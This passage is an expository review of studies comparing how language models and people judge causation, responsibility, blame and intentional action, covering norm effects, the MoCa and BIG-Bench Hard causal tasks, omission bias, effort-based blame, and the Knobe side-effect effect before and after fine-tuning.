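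The formula correctly predicts the direction of effects but is poor at predicting their size. If Suzy's instructions to be in the room make $P(A)$ 0.9, then Billy's strength when both are needed must lie between 0.9 and 1, whatever his own instructions. Yet breaking a rule raised people's ratings by more than two points. Icard and colleagues tested only predictions about direction, and the formula should not be used for more than that.

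The lower ratings when either act is enough are hard to explain on Alicke's view that wanting to blame someone makes observers exaggerate that person's causal role. Observers who wanted to blame Billy for being in the room should call him more of a cause however the detector works. Icard and colleagues accept that blame may still have some influence. In the one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised the causal rating by less, perhaps because people are reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with a success. Kirfel and Lagnado add in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition* that experimenters often neglect what the agents in such stories know, although the path model suggests that this knowledge should affect blame.

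### What the MoCa stories showed about models in 2023

Nie and colleagues built *MoCa* largely from experiments like these. It has 144 stories about causes, taken from 20 papers, and 62 moral dilemmas, taken from 4. In one causal story, Suzy is sitting on a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Billy, who is not allowed on, climbs up, and the horse breaks. People tend to agree that Billy caused it to break. The moral dilemmas are about whether an act that harms some people to save others is permissible.

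Nie and colleagues sorted both human and model answers to each story into yes, no and ambiguous (for people, 40% to 60% saying yes), then counted the matches. Of the models they tested, GPT-4 agreed with people most often, on 43.1% of causal stories and 41.9% of moral ones. These scores are low even for a three-way choice. A program that always answered "no" would have scored 35% on the causal stories, because people answered no to 50 of the 144. One that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 47% on the moral stories, beating GPT-4, because people's answers to 29 of the 62 were ambiguous. GPT-4 did better on stories with a clear human answer. Given one moral story that people answered yes and one that they answered no, it would rank the yes story above the no story about 74% of the time, compared with 61% for causal stories and 50% for guessing.

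Nie and colleagues also calculated factor effects, and the main results are below. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are versions of GPT-3.5, and "ChatGPT" is its chat version.

| Factor | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Event was abnormal | More often a cause, by about 25 percentage points | Stronger effect in text-davinci-003; none in three small models |
| Norm was prescriptive or statistical | Breaking a prescriptive norm more often a cause | GPT-4, Claude v1 and text-davinci-002 agreed; text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT leaned strongly to statistical norms |
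| Harm would have happened anyway | Act more permissible | Especially strong in GPT-4, Claude v1 and ChatGPT |
| Agent used personal force, such as a push | Act less permissible | Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT agreed |
| Act also saved the agent | Act more permissible | Claude v1 and some small models agreed; GPT-4, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 favoured acts that saved only others |

The leaning towards statistical norms is strange because text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 are so closely related. The main difference is that OpenAI fine-tuned the later version using human ratings of its answers. Between the two versions, agreement on moral stories fell from 32.3% to 20.2%, while agreement on causal stories rose from 37.8% to 41.3%, which is within the margin of error. However, the stories about habits may differ from the stories about rules in other ways. To show that a model puts one kind of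 norm ahead of the other, researchers would need stories where the two conflict, like the one about assistants who never took the pens they were allowed to take.

The models' disagreements with people don't seem to come from failing to notice the relevant factors. Nie and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 a few labelled examples and asked it which factors a story contained, such as whether an event was abnormal or whether an agent knew what would happen. It was right for 85.5% of causal factors and 70.9% of moral ones, yet its verdicts matched people's on little more than a third of the causal stories. The researchers also asked four models to explain 80 verdicts that differed from people's. The smallest model got the facts of the story wrong in 8 of its 10 explanations of causal verdicts, and GPT-4 in none. These explanations are only modest evidence, since a model can get the facts right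 in an explanation that has little to do with how it reached its verdict.

### When either act would have been enough

Almeida and colleagues repeated the experiment on forbidden acts with four models. Each model gave only about six replies per version of each story. When the outcome required both acts, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause, as people do, but the effect for Claude 2.1 was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

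When either act was enough, the models disagreed. The table gives the standardised effect of breaking the rule in those stories, with 95% confidence intervals. A negative number means the rule-breaker seemed less of a cause. The human figure is calculated from the averages and standard deviations in the original experiment.

| | Effect when either act was enough | Correlation with people across all versions |
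|---|---|---|
| People | −0.47 | |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 (−1.44 to 0.19) | −0.01 |
| Llama 2 | −0.33 (−0.91 to 0.26) | 0.40 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.71 (0.08 to 1.35) | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 | 1.20 (0.58 to 1.82) | 0.68 |

GPT-4's ratings had the highest correlation with people's, but GPT-4 also showed the largest effect in the opposite direction to theirs. Claude 2.1 showed almost exactly the human effect, though its ratings did not correlate with people's. Almeida and colleagues conclude that Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 share the human pattern, but the evidence is weak because the intervals for both models include zero. There is stronger evidence that GPT-4 and Gemini Pro depart from the pattern. GPT-4 also always gave a rating of exactly 4, the middle of the scale, when nobody had broken a rule, whether the outcome required both acts or only one.

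These models date from 2023, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer ones.

### Benchmarks of actual causation

Actual causation concerns whether one particular event caused another, rather than whether, say, smoking causes cancer in general. A common test of it is the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of tasks chosen because they were difficult for earlier models. The task has 187 stories, 141 with a question about causation and 46 with a question about intention. The correct answer is the one most participants gave in the original experiments. Nie and colleagues submitted an early version of their stories to the collection the task comes from, so their test probably overlaps with this one.

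Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested six models on this task. Overall scores ranged from 62.4% for GPT-4o to 69.2% for DeepSeek-V3, close to the human average of 69.6%. On the questions about causation alone, GPT-4o scored 54.9% and the best model 67.2%, while all six scored between 73% and 85% on intention. The human average is low because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the majority's. If 51% of participants said yes and 49% said no, everyone in the 49% is marked wrong. A model that scores 69% therefore matches the majority about as often as a typical participant does. A model that had learned what most people think could in principle do much better, and the best human scored 100%.

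Zhang and colleagues then built a procedure in which the model lists the events in a story and labels each one, for example as necessary, sufficient, intentional or a breach of a norm. A fixed set of rules, rather than the model, turns these labels into a final verdict of yes or no.

One label, "token cause", comes from a definition by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. They call an event a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. In testing this, we can hold some of the other facts as they actually were. Suppose the tenant's pot breaks a window just before a neighbour's stone would have. Without the pot, the stone would have broken the window. But if we hold fixed the fact that the stone never touched the glass, the window would not have broken without the pot, so the pot counts as a cause.

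In one of the stories, Janet forgets to oil a factory's machines, which is her job. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil them and notices the lapse but does nothing, and a machine breaks down. Most people say that Kate's inaction caused the breakdown, even though oiling was not her job. The rules lead to the same answer, because the machine would have kept running if Kate had oiled it, and she knowingly left it unoiled.

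With this procedure, GPT-4's score rose from 66.8% to 75.5%, and GPT-4o's from 62.4% to 74.1%. The gain may be partly due to rules that fit these particular stories. Zhang and colleagues labelled 133 of the stories by hand and used them to make a larger test of 1,093, of which GPT-4o wrote 930 by rewriting others. They kept the original answers for the rewritten stories and did not test whether people would still give them. To check the answers, they applied their own rules to the labels, and every rewritten story passed. A system that labels those stories correctly and follows the rules would therefore score 100% on them, even if people judged the causes differently.

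On the larger test, two reasoning models did worse without the procedure than any of the ordinary models. QwQ-32B scored 55.0% and DeepSeek-R1 57.1%, while answering yes every time would score 53.8%. Zhang and colleagues take this to show that reflection needs guidance from theory. It may also be that some of the test's answers no longer fit the rewritten stories, in which case careful reading could lower a model's score. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 65.75%.

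Writing out steps does help with another kind of causal judgment. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), models and people judged how probable an effect was, given which of its causes were present. Models whose direct answers had agreed less with people's agreed more after step-by-step reasoning, with rank correlations of up to about 0.85. But estimating a probability is a different task from choosing one cause among several, and whether someone broke a norm need not affect the estimate.

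### Actions and omissions

The verdict on Kate is somewhat unusual, because people tend to name actions as causes more readily than omissions. They also tend to judge harmful actions as worse than equally harmful omissions, which psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good. When a dilemma set costs and benefits against moral rules, they usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more than people.

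A second study, with 490 participants, again found a bias toward inaction, and all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no". These biases are easy to confuse because either one would lead a model to answer "no" to "Should she pull the lever?" Researchers can tell them apart only by rewording the question so that "yes" means doing nothing. When Cheung and colleagues varied the phrasing, the models' decisions changed even though the physical action stayed the same. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases were still strong in more naturalistic situations, where human participants showed neither.

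The stronger preference for inaction fits what Nie and colleagues noticed in *MoCa* when they read the explanations of GPT-4 and two other models. The models tended to stay passive even when acting could save more people. But *OMIT the Action* (2026), which introduces a larger test of omission bias, points out that Cheung and colleagues' measurement depends on only 13 pairs of vignettes and a few families of models. It also objects that the dilemmas only set utilitarian views against rule-based ones, although moral views conflict in other ways too.

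The dilemmas are also limited as evidence about blame because they ask what someone should do. As with the trolley prompts, safety training could make a model cautious in its advice without affecting how it judges someone afterwards. A model that advises against pulling the lever might still blame a bystander who let five people die. To find out, researchers would have to ask models to rate blame for matched actions and omissions.

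### Error or a different standard

Some departures from human judgment are clearly errors. If a model thinks that the merry-go-round horse could hold two children, it has misread the story. But questions about probability can also have right answers that people may miss, and on those a model can improve by becoming less like people. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four models problems in which two independent causes can produce the same effect. For example, either rain or a sprinkler can make a lawn wet. If we find the lawn wet, then learn that the sprinkler was on, rain becomes less likely. GPT-4o and Claude followed this principle, known as explaining away, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro did not. Dettki and colleagues describe the models as ranging from human-like to normatively correct.

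Choosing *the* cause, by contrast, may not be a purely factual question. The horse broke under the weight of both children, so someone who insists that Suzy was as much a cause as Billy has made no factual mistake. *Following the FAD* argues that several formal theories of causation, including two that take account of norms, fail to match people's judgments in variations on a simple scenario. It proposes a fix that draws on the view that ordinary talk about what someone caused is closely tied to responsibility. If that view is right, a chatbot that uses "caused" in a strict sense could mislead someone who asks who caused an accident, because that person is probably using the word in the ordinary way and so asking a different question.

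A model with a different standard should at least apply it consistently. The tendency to answer "no" is inconsistent, because the verdict changes with the phrasing even though the act stays the same. A preference for inaction can be consistent, and many philosophers defend the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The leaning of text-davinci-003 towards statistical norms is harder to classify. It involves no obvious mistake, but a closely related model lacked it, so it looks more like an accident of training than a principled standard for judging causes.

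GPT-4 tends to inflate the rule-breaker's role even when either person's act was enough to set off the detector. Almeida and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may moralise causation more than people do, or may be less sensitive to how the acts combine. Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking GPT-4 whether the detector would have gone off without Billy, the rule-breaker. If it correctly answered yes but still rated him as more of a cause because he broke the rule, it would be giving more weight to the rule than people do. If it answered no, it would have misunderstood how the detector worked.

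## Dividing responsibility among several people

If the tenant knocked the pot, her flatmate had put it on the railing and the landlord had never fixed the railing, the owner of the dented car may care more about how responsible each of them is than about which event was *the* cause. A yes-or-no test of causation does little to divide responsibility, and in a large group it can imply that no one is responsible. When a committee passes a motion by 11 votes to 0, for example, no single vote made the difference, because the motion would have passed without it.

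### Counting the changes that would make a vote decisive

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, proposed a way round this in 2004. For each person, count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on what that person did, and call the smallest such number $k$. Then

$$\text{degree of responsibility}=\frac{1}{1+k}$$

Someone whose act was not a cause gets 0. In the 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch sides before a given member's vote decided the result, so $k$ is 5 and each member's responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each majority member's vote already decides the result, so $k$ is 0 and each of the six gets 1, while the five who voted the other way get 0.

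The six winners' numbers in the close vote add up to 6, so these numbers are not shares of a fixed total. In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) point out that the law works similarly, because a murderer does not get a shorter sentence merely for having accomplices. Their experiments suggest that people don't simply divide up a fixed amount of responsibility either.

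The measure also depends on how individual contributions combine. Suppose all four members of a team fail their tasks. If one pass would have been enough for the team to win, each member gets a score of 1, because any of them could have saved the team. If the team needed four passes, each gets 1/4, because three others would have had to pass before one person's failure mattered. This difference is a little hard to accept if all four were equally lazy. The measure also ignores norms. Suzy and Billy each get 1 if both are needed to set off the motion detector and 1/2 if either is enough, whether or not Billy was supposed to be in the room.

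Chockler and Halpern define blame as the responsibility a person should have expected to bear given what they knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Their definition is much narrower than blame in the path model, because they deliberately leave out intentions and the other actions a person could have chosen.

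People's judgments only partly follow the measure. In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) asked participants about votes in political committees. Participants held a member more responsible when the member's vote came closer to deciding the result, but also when it was surprising, such as a vote against the member's own party. Lagnado and colleagues add that judgments also depend on how important a person seemed to the outcome before anyone acted. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants thought a victim was less likely to have died without the first agent (a 15% chance) than without the second (23%), but they still tended to blame the second agent more.

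### Strength, effort and force

Votes are all alike, but people who work together can differ in ability and effort. Xiang, Landy and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Actual and counterfactual effort contribute to responsibility attributions in collaborative tasks*, with 717 participants in four experiments, and then checked the result on data from another 99. Two game-show contestants try to lift a box. Each has a strength from 1 to 10, which is the most force they can exert, and an effort from 0% to 100%. Each contestant's force is strength times effort, and the box goes up if their combined force at least equals its weight.

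Suppose A and B try to lift a box that weighs 5. A has strength 8 and makes 25% effort, while B has strength 2 and makes 100% effort. Each exerts a force of 2, so the lift fails. The researchers compared people's ratings with seven cognitive models, which are simple rules for assigning blame or credit. The rules give the following blame in this invented case. A's and B's blame can be compared only within a row, because the rows use different scales.

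| Rule | Blame after a failed lift | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 10 minus force | 8 | 8 |
| Strength | Strength | 8 | 2 |
| Effort | 1 minus effort | 0.75 | 0 |
| Own counterfactual | Chance that this person could have changed the result | 0.84 | 0 |
| Partner's counterfactual | 1 minus the partner's chance | 1 | 0.16 |
| Both counterfactuals | Average of the two rows above | 0.92 | 0.08 |
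| Combined | Average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.835 | 0.04 |

The counterfactual rules cover every higher level of effort a contestant could have made, in steps of one percentage point. A had 75 such levels, from 26% to 100%. Lifting the box required a force of 3 from A, or 37.5% effort, so 63 of the 75 levels (0.84) would have been enough. B was already trying as hard as possible and could not have changed the outcome. This measure is close to capacity in the path model, except that here a partner's capacity counts too. After a successful lift, the rules instead measure how easily the pair would have failed if one of them had tried less.

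A and B are equally to blame under the force rule, while A gets all the blame under the effort rule. The combined rule fits people's ratings best, with correlations of 0.92 for blame after failures and 0.90 for credit after successes.

### How ten language models assigned blame and credit

Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Actual or counterfactual?*, gave the same task to ten language models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. They told the models each contestant's strength, effort and force, the weight of the box and the result, and asked for a rating from 0 to 10. They asked about one contestant at a time, in both orders, and averaged the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. The seven rules have no parameters to fit, so the table simply gives the correlations of each model's ratings with two of the rules.

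| Model | Failure: force | Failure: combined | Success: force | Success: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −0.38 | −0.33 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.35 | −0.13 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.32 | −0.29 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
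| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.78 | −0.49 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The successful lifts hardly distinguish the two rules. For every model except GPT-3.5, the two correlations are within 0.05 of each other, so a model could follow either rule and score about the same. For the failed lifts, the force rule fits blame better than the combined rule in seven of the ten models, by 0.19 to 0.61.

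The two Qwen models are exceptions. Force (0.41), the combined rule (0.43) and effort alone (0.45) fit the larger model's blame ratings about equally well, but none fits closely. The smaller model's ratings had a correlation of −0.78 with the force rule, meaning it gave more blame to contestants who had lifted more. GPT-3.5 did the same, but less consistently.

Larger models generally judge failures more as people do. Among the Llama models, the correlation with the combined rule that people follow rises from −0.29 for the smallest model to 0.38 for the largest. The correlation with the force rule is 0.32 for the smallest, 0.73 and 0.49 for the two middle-sized models, and 0.62 for the largest. Because the force rule has the higher correlation at every size, the larger Llama models resemble people more but have not switched to the combined rule.

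Xiang and colleagues suggest that models may be worse at working out whether more effort would have turned a failure into a success than whether less effort would have turned a success into a failure. A simpler possibility is that some models don't reverse the order of their ratings when they assign blame. Giving credit by force means returning a higher number for the contestant with the higher force, while assigning blame by force means returning a lower one. The blame ratings from GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen model look like credit ratings, with higher numbers for higher force.

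### Bonuses instead of blame

A companion paper, *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025), helps to separate these explanations. The researchers looked more closely at three of the ten models, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4, using 55 scenarios in which the two contestants always had the same strength, effort or force.

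When the contestants had exerted equal force, as A and B do, all three models gave them similar blame, whereas people blamed the stronger one, who had tried less, more. When the contestants had made equal effort, the models blamed the weaker one more, and people blamed both about the same. People did not quite follow the combined rule in this case either, because its counterfactual half gives the stronger contestant at least as much blame as the weaker one, and more whenever extra effort by the stronger one was more likely to lift the box.

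In a second experiment, the researchers asked the models how large a bonus to give each contestant, again from 0 to 10. The contestants had not known about the bonus, so they could not have adjusted their effort to earn it. The human ratings came from *People reward others based on their willingness to exert effort*, by Xiang, Landy and colleagues. They correlated with effort at 0.98 after failures and 0.97 after successes. The models' ratings again followed force instead.

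| Judgment | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame after failure | −0.11 | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Credit after success | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Bonus after failure | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bonus after success | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

The lifts failed in the same way in both experiments, but all three models matched people much better when asked about bonuses than about blame. This may be partly because people used a simpler rule for bonuses. But GPT-4o mini also followed the force rule itself much more closely after failures, at 0.73 for bonuses compared with 0.35 for blame. Its trouble with failures therefore seems to come partly from the blame question, where a larger contribution should lead to a lower number. The blame question does not explain why the models preferred force to effort, since they also did so for bonuses.

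Xiang and colleagues offer several untested explanations for that preference. People value effort partly because it shows a willingness to contribute, and because those who try hard are more likely to improve, but text from the internet may emphasize results more. The models might also be poor at counterfactual reasoning, or might not treat it as relevant to judging a teammate. The researchers propose telling the models that the contestants will work together again, to see whether they then give effort more weight.

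Judging people by their output is easier to defend when assigning rewards than when assigning blame. Many employers pay by the piece. But B did everything B could, and an employer who asked a chatbot why a project failed would probably not expect it to blame the weakest team member for being weak.

### What the numbers leave out

The prompts in the box-lifting studies gave effort and force as explicit numbers, so a model could use either one without having to infer it. The preference for force therefore can't be explained by effort being harder to find. In ordinary life, though, people infer a colleague's effort from how they behave and what they have managed before. The studies can't show whether a model would make the same inference, or how much weight it would then give to effort. The instructions also said that force alone determined whether the box went up. A model might favour force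 for that reason and judge differently in a story where no quantity determines the result.

The counterfactual rules depend on whether A could have lifted the box by trying harder, which the prompts did not state. A low correlation with those rules could mean that a model failed to work this out, or that it could have done so but gave it no weight. The models had to answer with a number without writing out any steps. They read text, while the human participants saw pictures. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one seems to have published a repeat with newer models or with reasoning models.

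*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models on 7,639 questions about responsibility and blame in written stories involving several people. In one story, a general orders a platoon leader to strike either of two abandoned buildings. The platoon leader picks one despite knowing that workers are cleaning it, and a soldier who also knows this carries out the strike. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as none, low, medium or high. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same answer as two psychologists 58% of the time, and its rankings of the people within a story had an average correlation of 0.63 with theirs.

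Most models chose the exact level of responsibility more accurately than the exact level of blame, but ranked people better by blame. They could often tell who deserved more blame even when they disagreed with the psychologists about how much. Among the 23 open models, larger ones again tended to agree more with the psychologists. But two psychologists are a narrow standard of human judgment, and Yu and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The stories also vary knowledge, duty and pressure from others instead of force and effort, so they don't test whether newer models still judge teammates mainly by output.

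The studies above all had models judge other people, but *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) had copies of Llama 3.3 70B divide credit and blame for results they had produced together. Each agent in a pair chose one of nine places to look for food, and the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices and shared the gain or loss. Richer places carried a greater risk of attack by a predator. The researchers compared 800 agents with 764 people who had done the same task. Both groups claimed more responsibility for successes than for failures, but the difference was larger for people (0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1) than for agents (0.031).

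People and agents also took more responsibility when they had made the riskier choice. For people, this effect was stronger after an attack (0.066) than after a success (0.042), so the bolder partner accepted more of the blame. For the agents, it was weaker after an attack (0.036) than after a success (0.049). This fits the finding that models and people differ most over failures. However, Okada and colleagues gave the agents written personalities to vary their willingness to take risks, which may have made them behave more rigidly. Llama 3.3 70B was also one of the ten models in the box-lifting study, so the result extends the finding to a new task but not to a new model.

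## Judging whether the harm was intentional

In the path model, once an onlooker knows that the tenant dented the car, they next judge whether she did it intentionally. This is easy if she aimed the pot at the car or if she tripped. It is harder if she hosed down her balcony knowing that the water would push the pot off, without wanting to dent the car but also without caring whether she did. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about cases like this, in which someone foresees a harm and goes ahead to achieve something else.

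### The chairman and the environment

The best-known case comes from the philosopher Joshua Knobe, who tested it on people in a Manhattan park in 2003. The vice-president of a company tells the chairman of the board that a new program will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman answers, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants as much profit as possible. The company starts the program, and it harms the environment. The other version is the same except that the program helps the environment, and the chairman doesn't care at all about helping it.

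Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had acted intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the help. Readers were also much more willing to blame him for the harm than to praise him for the help. The samples were small, and *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds classic experiments so that language models can take part, reports 39 readers per version. In Knobe's second experiment, 42 people read about a lieutenant whose order had a side effect on his soldiers, and the figures were 77% for harm and 30% for help. Large international teams have since repeated the chairman result, so the side-effect effect is not in much doubt.

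The puzzle is that the chairman states the same attitude in both cases. He knows what the program will do to the environment, and he has no desire for it to happen. Malle and colleagues include a desire for the outcome among the ordinary criteria for an intentional act, so by those criteria he neither harmed nor helped the environment intentionally.

### Bias, norms or attitudes

Almeida and colleagues note that many researchers regard the effect as a bias. On this view, "intentionally" is a neutral word about what someone believed and wanted, and people misapply it because they are annoyed with the chairman. Calling the harm intentional makes it easier to justify blaming him. This explanation applies Alicke's idea of blame validation to intention instead of cause, and it implies that most of Knobe's readers made a mistake.

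Knobe argued in 2010 that people made no mistake in judging that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but did not help it intentionally. In his view, norms are part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. People decide whether the chairman acted intentionally by asking whether he was favourable enough towards the outcome, and how favourable is enough depends on the outcome. We expect a decent person to be somewhat reluctant to harm the environment, so complete indifference is favourable enough for the harm to count as intentional. We also expect a decent person to be somewhat keen to help it, so the same indifference is not favourable enough for the help to count as intentional. In the same way, a drink at room temperature is warm for a beer and cold for a coffee. The idea resembles the account of causation that Knobe developed with Icard and Kominsky, in which norms affect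 the alternatives that people compare an event with.

Others think the chairman's attitudes only look the same in the two versions. In the harm version he has a reason to stop and overrides it, accepting the damage to get the profit. In the help version he has no such reason, since anyone who wanted the profit would start the program whether or not they cared about the environment. People can therefore infer a good deal about his values from his decision in the harm version and almost nothing in the help version, and they may be responding to that difference. Malle and colleagues made a similar reply about the driver hurrying home to hide cocaine. The reply is a little less convincing here, because the chairman announces his indifference in both versions, so readers have less to infer.

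These accounts make different predictions about a story in which the program breaks an unjust law as a side effect and readers are glad that it does. If people call the chairman's breach intentional only because they want to blame him, they should not call it intentional here. If the concept of intentional action is sensitive to broken norms, they may still say that he broke the law intentionally. The attitude account also allows this answer, because he still had to disregard a reason not to go ahead. Researchers would need to ask a further question about what the chairman values to distinguish that account from Knobe's.

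As with Alicke's driver, a language model could learn this pattern from human writing, so finding it in a model is poor evidence about which account is right for people. Which account is right still affects how we should evaluate the model. If the pattern is a bias, developers have a reason to remove it, but if it reflects what "intentionally" means, a model without it would be misusing the word.

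### Three unanimous models

Almeida and colleagues gave the chairman story to their four models from 2023, collecting about 100 replies from each. As in the human experiment, each model first rated the chairman's blame or praise from 0 to 6 and then answered whether he had acted intentionally. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2.1 always answered yes for the harm and no for the help. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference. The association between version and answer is measured from 0 (the version made no difference) to 1 (it determined every answer). It was 0.39 for Llama 2, 1 for the other three models and about 0.59 for people, calculated from the 2003 percentages.

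The unanimous models gave the majority's answer to both stories, but they didn't reproduce the variation in people's answers. Among Knobe's readers, 18% thought that the harm was unintentional, and 23% thought that the help was intentional. Luck doesn't explain the models' uniformity, because a model that said yes to the harm with a probability of 0.82 would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of giving fifty yeses in a row. The unanimous models would still get full marks on a benchmark that treats the majority answer as correct, such as the causal judgment task in BIG-Bench Hard.

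Unanimous answers also exaggerate how many individual people show the effect. Knobe's participants each read only one version, so we don't know how many would have changed their answer between the two. If a single group had read both stories and given the same percentages, between 59% and 77% of them would have called the harm intentional and the help unintentional. The other 23% to 41% would have answered differently, for example by saying that neither was intentional because the chairman wanted neither. That position is defensible, but three of the four models never called the harm unintentional.

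The blame ratings are weak evidence that Claude 2.1's answers about intention did not come from a wish to justify blame, or anything resembling one. Those answers switched completely between the two versions, but the model's ratings differed far less than people's did, and it gave the chairman exactly 3 for praise every time. If such a wish had produced the answers, the two changes should have been closer in size. Twelve of Claude 2.1's ratings for the harm were unusable, so its true blame ratings might have been a little different. GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Llama 2 differed from people in another way, giving the chairman more blame and more praise.

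An older model, GPT-3.5, did this to an extreme degree. In *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023), it gave the chairman "a lot of blame" for the harm in 100% of replies and "a lot of praise" for the help in 99.2%. People are reluctant to praise someone for a benefit he didn't care about, so GPT-3.5 matched the human pattern for blame but not for praise, and its answers hardly varied.

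### Do newer models still show the effect?

Newer models at least distinguish the two stories in the same direction as people do. Liu and colleagues repeated both of Knobe's experiments, as part of a set of twelve, on ten newer models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano. Each model's score, from 0 to 1, is the probability that its data and people's data support the same conclusion about whether an effect exists. On Knobe's experiments, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.998 and GPT OSS 120b scored 0.997. GPT OSS 120b is a reasoning model, so writing out intermediate steps doesn't necessarily remove the effect.

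This score does not measure the size of the effect, however. A model that answered 100% and 0% would score close to 1, as would one that answered 82% and 23%. Liu and colleagues separately measure whether effects are the right size, but only for all twelve experiments together. The best result on that measure was 0.265, compared with about 0.93 for an ideal repeat with human participants, and the models' effects tended to be more extreme than people's. Some newer models therefore probably still exaggerate the difference between harm and help, though the chairman story could be an exception. Nobody seems to have published the percentages that current reasoning models give for the story, or compared one model's answers with and without written reasoning.

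The chairman story is also among the most famous in its field, so models may be repeating an answer from their training data. Liu and colleagues tested this by rewording the materials and, separately, by replacing names with generic descriptions. The average score of four models fell only from 0.968 to 0.924 with the rewording and 0.916 with the generic descriptions. The researchers also asked models to name the source. DeepSeek V3.2 identified Knobe's study every time and GPT OSS 120b only 5% of the time, but both reproduced the effect almost perfectly, so a model can show the effect without being able to name the study. However, the reworded stories still have an indifferent agent and a side effect that is either harmful or helpful, and a model could have learned to respond to that combination even if it can't identify the source.

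At least one model could state the pattern as a rule. Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025), in *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, gave GPT-4.1 a large set of solved examples from the causal judgment task and asked it to write a short guide to answering similar questions. The guide named the Knobe effect and gave the expected answers, that a harmful side effect is intentional and a helpful one is not. GPT-4.1 may have drawn the rule from the examples, but presumably not the name. A model that applied such a rule strictly would give the unanimous answers that Almeida and colleagues found, because the rule describes only the majority's judgment.

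### The effect before and after fine-tuning

Companies rarely release the pretrained versions of their best models, which makes it hard to find out where a pattern like this comes from. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) used open models from Meta, Mistral and Google, whose pretrained and finetuned versions are both available. The 80 short scenarios came from earlier research, and 40 had a harmful side effect while 40 had a helpful one. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The model rates from 0 to 10 whether Bill intentionally caused the deaths.

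Each model rated every scenario 283 times, to match the number of people in an earlier study. The temperature varied at random between 0.85 and 1.15 to produce a spread of answers. Raimondi and colleagues subtracted the average rating for the helpful scenarios from the average for the harmful ones. They did the same for smaller and larger versions in two of the model families. The human figures come from a separate study, in which 22 people rated 20 of the 80 scenarios.

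| | Pretrained: harm / help | Difference | Fine-tuned: harm / help | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3.63 / 3.68 | −0.05 | 6.97 / 5.27 | 1.70 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.59 / 5.35 | 0.24 | 8.15 / 6.55 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.61 / 3.55 | 0.06 | 8.06 / 6.39 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.56 / 3.65 | −0.09 | 7.76 / 4.68 | 3.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.76 / 4.25 | 0.51 | 9.92 / 6.09 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.83 / 4.44 | 0.39 | 9.83 / 3.76 | 6.07 |
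| People | | | 7.62 / 4.47 | 3.15 |

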